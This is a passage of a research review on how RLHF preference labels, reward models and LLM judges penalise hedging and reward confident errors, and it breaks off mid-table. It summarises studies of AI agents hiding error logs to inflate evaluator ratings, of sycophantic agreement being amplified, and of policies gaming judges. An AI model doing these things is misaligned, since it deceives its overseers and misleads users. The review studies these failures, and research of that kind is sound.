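Random flips therefore pull the break-even probability towards 50% from either side. They weaken a severe penalty for wrong answers and slightly strengthen one that was too light. The order of the outcomes stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels flip. A developer who knows e can recover the original split by solving the equation above for q. The noise-corrected losses in a later section build on this idea.

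Labellers may also make more errors when the two answers are closer in quality. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) considers this more realistic than uniform flips, since people disagree most about close calls. The standard model of such noise sets the chance of picking A at σ(d/T), where d is A's quality minus the other answer's and T is the labeller's "temperature". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that doubling T has the same effect as halving every difference in quality, so an accuracy of 90% on a pair falls to 75%. Gaps of 2 and 6 become 1 and 3, but their ratio is unchanged, so the break-even probability stays at 75%.

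A reward gap of 1 could come from careful people comparing similar answers or from careless people comparing very different ones. During tuning, smaller gaps also count for less against the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the policy changes less unless the developers reduce that penalty.

### Mistakes that lean one way

Some lopsided labelling errors are equivalent to random ones. For example, a labeller may favour whichever answer appears first. Suppose this bias leads to a wrong pick 15% of the time when the better answer is second, and 5% of the time when it is first. If the developers shuffle the order, the bias affects both answers equally, and the result is the same as random flips at 10%. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a general equivalence of this kind under certain conditions.

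Shuffling does not reduce mistakes that depend on an answer's content. Suppose labellers pick a right answer over an abstention 95% of the time, pick an abstention over an error they notice equally often, and treat any error they miss as a right answer.

| Share of errors missed | Labellers pick abstention over wrong answer | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 50% |
| 20% | 77% | 29% |
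| 39% | 60% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |

Randomly flipping 39% of the labels would shrink both gaps to about 0.40 and leave the break-even probability at 50%. If labellers instead miss 39% of the errors, only the gap that penalises wrong answers shrinks. If they miss more than 50%, the reward model scores errors above abstentions. Collecting more labels from the same people doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the incorrect split more precise.

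In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the theory for one such bias, a preference for answers that agree with a user's false belief. They imagine comparing every agreeing answer with every correcting one and averaging the log-odds that labellers choose the agreeing answer. If the choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing answers have the higher mean score exactly when this average is positive.

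Answers that agree with an error can win most comparisons and still score lower on average than corrections, because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer the agreeing answer to each of nine corrections, but 99% prefer the tenth correction, which is excellent, to the agreeing answer. Labellers then pick agreement 54% of the time overall, but its average log-odds of being picked are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the corrections score higher on average.

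Light tuning shifts the policy towards whichever group has the higher mean score, but under heavy tuning a few very high-scoring answers can determine the direction instead. Shapira and colleagues also show that the size of the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting model's chance of agreeing with the user. A model that almost never agrees that Sydney is the capital will therefore hardly shift, while one that agrees about half the time will shift most. Users most need to know when a model is this uncertain.

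They suggest that the bias may arise because a labeller finds agreement more supportive or shares the user's misconception. If the second cause matters, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, though they offer this as a conjecture. Their theorems assume unlimited data and exact optimisation.

### Evaluators who see only part of the picture

A labeller who can't check an answer has to go by how it looks. Lang, Foote and colleagues model this situation formally in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). The evaluator sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares the two options by their expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it learns how good each option looks to the evaluator.

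When a labeller can't check an answer, the penalty reflected in their rankings depends on how much they trust chatbots in general. For the user in the earlier example, a right answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3. A labeller who can't check the capital, but trusts chatbots to be right 90% of the time, expects any plain answer to be worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, whether it is Canberra or Sydney. This labeller prefers a guess to an abstention even when the policy has a 50% chance of being right and guessing actually averages −1. A labeller who expected chatbots to be right only half the time would expect −1 from every answer and would prefer an abstention even to the correct answer, Canberra.

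Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy looks best to the evaluator but isn't, it must have at least one of two faults compared with a truly best policy. In "deceptive inflation", the evaluator overestimates the policy's results by more, and the results look better overall. In "overjustification", the policy gives up real value to keep the evaluator from underestimating its results. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees.

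Scott Emmons, a co-author, explained both terms using a child's chores in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. A child who sweeps dirt under the couch is inflating, while one who carries the broom past parents trying to watch television is overjustifying. Neither definition requires intent from an AI system, because it can find the behaviour by trial and error. Guessing "Sydney" for a labeller who can't check counts as inflating, and padding a right answer with unwanted sources would count as overjustifying.

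The paper's main example is a software agent that installs two packages and can hide error messages. If the log contains nothing about the second package, the evaluator may suspect a hidden failure or may assume the agent never tried to install it. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough, hiding the errors earns the most reward. In a second example, the evaluator's suspicion leads the agent to fill the log with details the evaluator would rather not read.

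Giving the reward model information about what evaluators can't see only partly fixes the problem. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so we can't learn from the evaluator's choices how they would value each case. Similarly, if labellers don't know whether Canberra or Sydney is the correct answer, we can learn from their choices only the average value they put on the two. In four small simulations, a learner given the evaluator's exact beliefs found the best policy in three, and Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

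### How much can developers recover?

Defenders of ranking can fairly reply to Schulman that if people's choices follow the logistic curve, and they see everything relevant, their choice probabilities determine the value of every option up to an added constant. Lang and colleagues cite this result as their starting point. Under these conditions, the amount of disagreement shows how far apart two options are in value, because people agree more as the difference grows.

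The reply depends on the assumed curve. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes an alternative where labellers' errors follow a bell curve. Fitting that alternative to the choices behind the gaps of 2 and 6 lowers the break-even probability from 75% to 70%. Zhao and colleagues consider a more troublesome case, where the chance of picking an option is proportional to its value. This is still a Bradley–Terry model, but the log-odds now give only the ratio of two values. Values of 10 and 1 produce the same choices as 0.1 and 0.01, so serious and trivial mistakes can again look alike. Zhao and colleagues add that developers mostly can't verify which curve is right.

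The name of the scores may encourage the confusion. Statisticians call the logarithm of an option's strength its "utility", as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) does, but Wang, Nagpal and colleagues warn in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) that these scores don't necessarily measure how much someone values an answer. Suppose 99% of people prefer one answer to a good reference answer, and 99.9% prefer another answer to the same reference. Most readers would see little difference between the two. But if β, which sets how tight the leash is, equals 1, tuning on the raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first's by about ten. A looser leash makes the factor larger.

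*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* argues instead that a reward model only has to put answers in the correct order. That is enough for picking the best of several finished answers, but deciding whether to guess also depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

Wang and colleagues replace each score r by log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference answer, so that gains above the reference count for less and less. They designed this to stop tuning from over-exploiting high scores, but it also changes the penalty for errors. With "I don't know" as the reference, the break-even probabilities of 12% and 50% in the earlier example rise to 26% and 78%. The labels and rankings stay the same, so developers who apply such a transformation are choosing a penalty, even if they don't intend to.

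Another option is to ask labellers how much better the preferred answer is. Some datasets record whether it is slightly or significantly better, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to use these grades. A margin loss requires a wider gap between the two answers' rewards when the preference is stronger. A scaled loss multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference. The soft-label method treats each grade as an invented percentage of labellers who prefer the answer, for example 95% for the strongest grade and 65% for the weakest, which in effect sets the reward gaps by hand.

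*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares the scaled and margin losses on a strong preference of grade 3. If the reward model already scores the better answer three points higher, the ordinary loss is 0.05, the scaled loss 0.15 and the margin loss 0.69, so the margin loss keeps training the model to widen the gap on a pair it already ranks correctly. If the worse answer is three points ahead, the losses are 3.05, 9.15 and 6.00. The scaled loss therefore concentrates on serious misrankings, and it gives less weight to slight preferences, where labelling mistakes are more common.

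Whether scaling raises the penalty for wrong answers depends on which people state stronger preferences. Suppose the 60% who pick the abstention notice the error and mark it "significantly better", with weight 3, while the 40% who pick the wrong answer mark it only "slightly better", with weight 1. The abstention then gets 82% of the weight, and its lead over the wrong answer grows from 0.41 to 1.50. If the gap between a right answer and an abstention stays at 2.94, the break-even probability rises from 12% to 34%. But people who miss the error may state equally strong preferences, since they think they are comparing a right answer with no answer. The weights then cancel, and the abstention's lead stays at 0.41.

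Afsharrad and colleagues object that all three methods rely on hand-picked numbers. They instead treat each grade as a range of score gaps and learn the boundaries during training. On 448 test comparisons with seven possible grades, their best version predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. They also fitted boundaries to reward models already trained with the three older methods, and the best of these reached 16.1% and 48.7%. Labellers' grades therefore contain information about size that the older methods lose.

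On a standard benchmark, an ordinary reward model made 433 errors and theirs made 282. The average gap by which the worse answer led in those errors fell from 3.827 to 0.501, but this could partly reflect a smaller scale of scores, because their method penalises large boundaries. Accuracy improved less consistently. Their best version had the highest average in seven of 12 comparisons across two benchmarks, three base models and two datasets.

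Labellers can also judge which of two preferences is stronger. *Adaptive Margin RLHF* learns margins from these judgements. In principle, this lets people say that the elevator mistake is worse than the acronym mistake without putting a number on either.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much money the improvement from one answer to another would be worth, for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. Each judgement took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on these prices predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone, though the comparison is not entirely even, because only the first model was trained on prices. The extra time was modest, and a developer may not need many such judgements. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting result in which the number of ratings needed to keep the loss within a constant factor grows only with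 the square of the logarithm of the number of options.

None of these labels can measure how bad an error is if the labeller didn't notice it. Someone who believes that Sydney is Australia's capital will pay for the wrong answer and grade it "significantly better" than "I don't know". We can't work out from theory how often this happens. The 95% and 60% in the examples are illustrations, and other percentages would give a harsh penalty, a fair one or none at all. We can only find out which of these RLHF produces by looking at people's actual choices.

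## What human labellers do with errors and hedges

Estimates of the share of preference labels that are wrong range from under 2% to nearly half. Much of this spread comes from how researchers count errors. Preference datasets rarely include correct answers to check the labels against, so researchers must infer mistakes, for example from disagreement between labellers.

### How many labels are wrong

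Any two of InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. Suppose every pair has a truly better answer, and each labeller independently misses it with probability e. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.726,

which gives an error rate of about 16%. But the same 72.6% would appear if everyone agreed on 45% of the pairs and the other 55% were matters of taste, which people settled as if by tossing a coin. In that case none of the labels is a mistake.

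Agreement also hides every mistake labellers share. Two people who both believe Sydney is the capital of Australia will agree that this wrong answer is correct. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, reports nearly 80% agreement among people and more than 90% among language models doing the same labelling. The models may agree more often because they make fewer mistakes than people or because they make the same mistakes as each other.

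Another approach is to use a model to look for implausible labels. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab on five datasets. This tool compares each label with a classifier's prediction and flags the labels that look wrong.

| Dataset | Labelled by | Labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
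| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of the 321,600 labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices between two answers. That is 39% of the labels, but it isn't an error rate. The labels appear to belong to single answers rather than pairs, because the method that Pan and colleagues propose learns from single answers with one label each. In HH-RLHF, an answer counts as rejected only because the labeller preferred the one beside it, so a classifier that assesses each answer alone will treat a decent answer that lost to an excellent one as mislabelled. Cleanlab flagged far fewer labels in HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, where each answer has its own rating.

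At most about 28% of these labels can be random mistakes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, predicted held-out labels from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF with 71.3% accuracy, and a large preference model trained on the same data reached about 72%. If 39% of the labels were random mistakes, even a model that always picked the better answer would match only 61% of them. The limit doesn't apply to systematic mistakes, because a model can learn to predict those.

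A label can also differ from a good prediction without being a mistake. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) treat mislabelled pairs separately from pairs whose answers are so close that the choice is nearly random. They add that a preferred answer can contain a made-up claim and a rejected one can contain sound reasoning, so even a correct label isn't reliable evidence about each sentence.

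People also contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the scores one rater gave to two similar items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the scores were at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, they were that far apart in 240 of 673. But in 392 of those 673 cases, the two prompts differed in meaning and one deserved a higher score, so a gap could be justified. Where the prompts meant the same thing, the scores were more than 15 points apart in 29% of cases.

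One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater gave conflicting scores to an identical exchange. They judged that the rater had no real opinion to report in 25 of them and had formed an opinion on the spot in 14. For example, one rater gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model an 87 and then a 54, perhaps thinking of its balance the first time and its evasiveness the second. Only four cases looked like confusion about the task.

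These cases mostly involve greetings, opinions and harm, not facts. Ghafouri and colleagues expect steadier judgements where one answer is clearly better. They also found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored harm about 13 points lower. Removing very inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive. Part of the link may be mechanical, though, since a rater who scores everything 100 is perfectly consistent.

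The most direct way to check labels is to compare them with a known answer, which is easier in robotics than in conversation. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's choices contradicted the programmed reward 60% of the time on one robotics dataset and 55% on another. The paper calls this noise, but random choices would contradict the reward only 50% of the time, so a rate of 60% suggests that people were judging something different from what the reward measures.

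None of these counts separates random mistakes from mistakes that lean one way, and this distinction matters more than the total. As the previous section showed, random flips pull the break-even probability towards 50%, while regularly missing errors pulls it towards zero. Schulman made a similar judgement on Talk RL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. He said that noise must be below some threshold for learning to work, but that a large noisy dataset can be as good as a smaller clean one, so "noise isn't the thing that worries me the most". He worried more about "consistent biases", such as raters often preferring longer answers, which produces very verbose models unless raters are told to reward brevity.

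### How labellers treat doubt

Labellers may also be consistently biased against hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by counting hedges such as "I'm not sure" and emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" in four datasets: HH-RLHF, OpenAI's comparisons of web-search answers, its comparisons of summaries, and a set of instruction-following pairs that, judging by its name, is synthetic.

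| | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Contains an emphatic phrase | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Both differences are small but statistically significant. In direct comparisons, labellers preferred plain texts, which don't mention confidence, to both hedged and emphatic ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones, and they chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones.

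If the 9% is a difference in percentage points, plain texts won about 54.5% of their comparisons with hedged texts, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.18. That is less than half the 0.41 in the previous section's example of a reward model that can't recognise errors. Even a flat penalty of 0.18 would leave the policy no incentive to hedge. Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model built on these datasets, and it penalised hedges much more.

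These counts can't prove that labellers dislike doubt in itself, because hedged answers are also more likely to be wrong. When Zhou and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine chatbots, 32% of the hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones. A labeller who cared only about correctness would therefore reject hedged answers more often. Hedged answers may also be vaguer. A search for words such as "perhaps" also can't easily separate a chatbot's own doubt from doubt expressed in a post it is summarising.

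To isolate the effect of the hedge, researchers would have to show labellers the same answer with and without "I'm not sure", using both right and wrong answers. That would measure separately how much a hedge hurts a right answer and how much it helps a wrong one. The dataset counts mix these two effects. They also can't show that the labels caused chatbots to sound confident, because the reward model and the tuning come between the labels and the chatbot's answers.

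Zhou and colleagues also studied how people respond to hedges. They asked 25 people 106 questions about the capitals of countries, chosen so that few would know the answers. Participants saw only the start of an imaginary assistant's reply, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on the assistant or look the answer up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic, and just as often when it was plain. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A plain statement therefore conveys about as much certainty as "I'm certain", so leaving out a justified hedge can mislead people even if the chatbot never claims to be sure.

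In a second experiment, new participants saw Marvin's full answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had decided well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer scored zero. This is the earlier scoring rule with a penalty of 1, so relying on an answer gains points on average when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

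When Marvin hedged its wrong answers and was emphatic about its right ones, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. Another group saw five emphatic wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They made the right decision 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, even though Marvin's confidence was reliable by then. A third group, which saw five needlessly hedged right answers, did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%.

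The group that met emphatic errors accepted 81% of Marvin's emphatic answers in the early rounds, when only 66% were correct. Zhou and colleagues describe this as relying on Marvin too much, but under the game's scoring, accepting every emphatic answer would have earned an average of 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points per answer, so someone who couldn't tell which were correct was right to accept them all. Zhou and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants, to remove people who weren't trying, so ordinary users may do less well.

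*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges that appear only when the AI system is wrong. These hedges cut people's acceptance of wrong contributions from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of right ones fell only from 79% to 74%. But the experimenters used the correct answers to decide where to place the hedges. Hedging helped much less when the system relied on its own uncertainty, because it flagged 13 right contributions along with 29 wrong ones. Acceptance then fell by 16 points on the errors it flagged and by 18 points on right contributions overall, and neither change was statistically significant.

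People can therefore benefit from hedges as users but prefer answers without them as labellers, possibly because a labeller, unlike a player in Marvin's game, loses nothing by trusting a wrong answer.

Instructions can have the opposite effect, as they may have done with InstructGPT. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a rubric that scores honesty by how well an answer's confidence matches its correctness. It puts correct, confident answers in the same category as answers that contain mistakes but include precise warnings about where they may be wrong. A rubric like this can score a hedged error higher than a confident error. However, it is written as a prompt for a language model, and it works only if the scorer can tell which answers are wrong.

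*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) gives people a related task. They see three answers to the same question from each of two versions of an assistant and judge which version better expresses how sure it is, ignoring length. Seeing three answers may help, because an assistant that names a different city each time has good reason to hedge. But the instructions also ask for natural and varied wording, so people could pick a version for its style.

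Preferences differ between datasets even without special instructions. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break data down into separate features, to find what people prefer without deciding in advance what to look for. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while the labellers of HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked them. They also found that users of LMArena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. This is only indirect evidence about abstention, because refusing a harmful request is different from saying "I don't know". But the differences between datasets do mean that a penalty found in one may not exist in another.

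### Whether labellers catch confident errors

In the previous section's example, the break-even probability fell to zero once labellers missed half of all errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that crowdworkers missed more than half. They started with 900 texts: news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten types of error, and another group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5.

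Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). A reward model that learned these preferences would favour guessing over abstaining. But the models being rated could usually have done these tasks, often from a text in the prompt, so most refusals deserved a low score.

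Hosking and colleagues then gave the models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the results themselves. Leaving out refusals, the share of texts with factual errors was:

| Style | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles by number of errors in the reverse of the correct order, finding the fewest in the assertive texts, which had the most. They reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious texts, about a fifth as many in ordinary texts and less than a tenth as many in assertive texts.

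The labellers could have looked up the facts, and their instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, and median pay was above £13 an hour, so they probably spent less than three minutes checking both texts for a list of possible errors. Schulman said on Talk RL that a single comparison could take a rater half an hour for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web. Those raters often knew nothing about the topic, but they could use the model's citations to check its claims. They also rated factual accuracy separately, but the team got little benefit from training on those ratings.

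The comparison between crowdworkers and researchers has weaknesses. The researchers checked 300 texts for each type of error, spread over five styles, so each of their percentages is probably based on 15 errors or fewer. They also admit their judgements weren't strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers' figures record majority votes, so a worker who spotted an error could be outvoted. Still, the gap is so wide for ordinary and assertive texts that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

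Assertive texts also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This correlation can't show that assertiveness caused the higher scores, because good answers may sound more assertive. The error counts are better evidence of bias, because the researchers checked the texts themselves and found that the assertive ones weren't more accurate.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether people prefer a correction to a persuasive false reply. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of replies, one that corrected the user with an explanation and one that convincingly agreed. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that the chatbot Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true.

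This test was unusually hard because each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, as judged by a preference model, and few labellers would see anything so persuasive in ordinary data. But it was also easier in one respect, because the crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconception, and Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias when people judge answers to their own questions.

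Sharma and colleagues also looked for this bias in existing labels. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature affected the labeller's choice when the others were equal. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, which is equivalent to a score gap of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

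An answer that matches a user's beliefs may be flattery, or the user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore grades agreement by whether the user's claim is valid. In HH-RLHF and two other datasets, preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. Some of the apparent preference for flattery was therefore sound judgement. The apparent bias against hedging could also shrink if researchers separated hedges on right answers from hedges on wrong ones.

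## Tests of finished reward models

A finished reward model will score any text, so researchers can easily study hedges on right and wrong answers separately by scoring each answer with and without "I'm not sure". Most tests have found that hedging lowers the score of a right answer, as it should, but also lowers the score of a wrong one.

### Early probes

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant, a project that built an open-source chatbot. The model had been trained on the four datasets in which they had counted hedges. They had the model score 183 question-and-reply pairs, using questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" and 30 phrases that chatbots often produce. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

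Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged replies implies that labellers would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. In the datasets, they chose plain texts over hedged ones only about 54.5% of the time. The reward model also scored emphatic replies 3.2 points below plain ones, although people in the same study relied on both about equally. Replies that didn't mention confidence at all scored highest, so the reward model wasn't simply rewarding confidence.

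The replies were only opening phrases, such as "I think it's", with no city after them. The test therefore can't show whether a hedge affects right and wrong answers differently. A reward model learns from finished answers, so its scores for unfinished ones may not mean much.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues tested reward models on complete answers. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, and added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the end of each answer. An instruction before the question explained the 0-to-10 scale. They drew high numbers at random from 7 to 10 and low numbers from 0 to 3, and compared four conditions.

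| Condition | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Better answer | Worse answer |
| Confidence reversed | Better answer, low confidence | Worse answer, high confidence |
| Better answer twice | High confidence | Low confidence |
| Worse answer twice | High confidence | Low confidence |

The test covered ArmoRM, a standard reward model, and a chatbot tuned with DPO, which can also serve as a reward model. Without confidence lines, both usually scored the better answer higher. When the worse answer had the high confidence line and the better answer the low one, they scored the worse answer higher much more often. When the two answers were identical, the copy with high confidence usually scored higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse of the original pair.

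Only the result for worse answers shows a fault, since a good answer deserves high confidence. But a "worse" answer in RewardBench isn't always false, because the benchmark also covers chat and safety. The reward models also had little chance to learn what the confidence scores mean, because preference datasets generally don't include them, as Leng and colleagues point out. A model might therefore treat a 9 at the end of an answer as a high grade for the answer.

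### Four versions of an answer

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested hedges on complete right and wrong answers. They argue that a reward model capable of the task should score the four versions in this order:

right and plain ≥ right but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and plain.

This order fits the hedging rule, but it doesn't specify how large the gaps should be, and it leaves out abstention. Because it allows ties, a reward model whose scores didn't depend on hedges at all would also satisfy it, even though hedging would then not increase a policy's reward.

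The plain answers had the form "The answer is Canberra", and the hedged ones "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra". Fein and colleagues used four sets of multiple-choice questions:

- MMLU, with 13,542 test questions on 57 academic subjects
- GSM8K-MC, with 7,468 school mathematics problems
- BigBench, with 5,567 questions from 18 varied tasks
- PlausibleQA, with 738 questions, each with the three most plausible wrong answers

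Three of their five reward models came from one series by the developer Skywork, including the model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Another came from the research institute AllenAI, and the fifth was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested.

| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Wrong answers that scored higher when hedged (range over datasets) | Accuracy lost when the right answer was hedged |
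|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4% | 0.7–10.0% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4% | 3.3–23.9% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8% | 5.6–62.6% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8% | 1.8–10.3% | 30.6 points |
| OpenAssistant | 26.4% | 26.7–38.9% | 9.4 points |

Overall, all five models scored unhedged wrong answers above hedged ones. This held in 19 of the 20 model-dataset pairs. The leading model on RewardBench 2 was among the most extreme. On school mathematics, hedging a wrong answer raised its score in only 0.7% of cases.

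The last column covers pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher, and it fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when only the right answer was hedged. If the averages give the four datasets equal weight, the published figures imply that accuracy fell from about 66% to 44%, below the 50% expected by chance. In 15 of the 20 cases, plain wrong answers scored higher than hedged right ones more often than not.

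The OpenAssistant model lost the least accuracy, but by the same calculation, its accuracy on plain answers was already about 50%, which is chance level. Among the four newer models, the smallest lost the most accuracy, and the leader on RewardBench 2 lost the second most. A high score on that benchmark therefore doesn't indicate that a reward model treats hedges well.

The one exception among the 20 cases was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, where hedging raised the score of 62.6% of wrong answers. Fein and colleagues also found that this model's scores for hedged answers on PlausibleQA varied with whether it ranked the plain answers correctly. It scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version 84.6% of the time when it ranked the plain answers correctly, but only 23.5% of the time when it ranked them incorrectly.

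The newer models rarely showed this pattern so clearly. In every other case, even on questions they got wrong, they scored the plain version of the right answer higher at least 78.9% of the time. Skywork-Llama-8B did so on 100% of the mathematics problems it got wrong, after rounding.

Fein and colleagues also tested this link between confidence and knowledge in a second way. They added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to each right answer and recorded which version scored highest. They used words rather than a numerical scale because some models gave particular numbers higher scores, which is also a reason for caution about Leng and colleagues' results. They then measured how strongly the highest-scoring level correlated with whether the reward model had picked out the right answer without a label. A useful reward model would favour "high" on questions where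 it could pick out the right answer and "low" on the rest.

| Reward model | Correlation between preferred confidence and correctness |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 |
| OpenAssistant | 0.001 |

Even the best correlation, 0.35, is weak. Squaring it shows that the two rankings share roughly 12% of their variation. Skywork-Llama-8B had this correlation but also the second-largest loss of accuracy from hedging. A reward model can apparently make some sensible distinctions between confidence labels and still penalise "I'm not entirely sure" almost everywhere.

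### What a policy would gain by hedging

By the hedging rule, a policy never gains from hedging if the reward model scores hedged wrong answers below unhedged ones. Skywork-Llama-8B scored them this way on nearly every school mathematics question. A policy would therefore gain by removing the hedge whether its confidence in the answer was 10% or 90%.

AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA could in principle reward some hedging. The exact threshold would depend on how many points a hedge loses and saves, which these percentages don't show. A reward model gives fixed scores, so the plain version would win 100% of the time whether the penalty on every hedged answer was 0.01 points or 10. The loss of accuracy is better evidence of the penalty's size, because it means that the penalty was often larger than the advantage a right answer had over a wrong one.

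The penalty also matters when developers use a reward model without tuning a policy. In best-of-N sampling, they generate several answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the question is what the capital of Australia is, and the candidates are "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra" and "The answer is Sydney". On most of the datasets, a reward model like these would more often score the confident wrong answer in such a pair above the hedged correct one.

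Some developers have had to guard against the opposite fault, too much hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes training for image captions in which a judge compares the claims in different captions. A policy might game such a judge by hedging everything, so the method allows each caption a number of uncertain phrases, based on its length, and reduces the reward if it uses more. One extra phrase reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by about 39%. The reduction doesn't depend on whether the hedged claims are right, so it limits the number of hedges but doesn't train the policy to choose which claims to hedge.

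### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models as judges, prompting them to grade or compare answers. Some preference datasets, such as UltraFeedback, get their labels this way, so a judge's bias against hedging can become a systematic labelling error. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges with a benchmark called EMBER. The question-answering part of EMBER uses 2,000 answers that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o added common hedges or emphatic phrases to these answers without changing their substance, and human annotators checked the results.

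Each judge saw the question, a correct reference answer and the answer to be graded, and had to mark that answer correct or incorrect. For the 1,000 answers that came from GPT-4, the judges passed these shares:

| Judge | Right answers passed: plain | Right answers passed: hedged | Wrong answers passed: plain | Wrong answers passed: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
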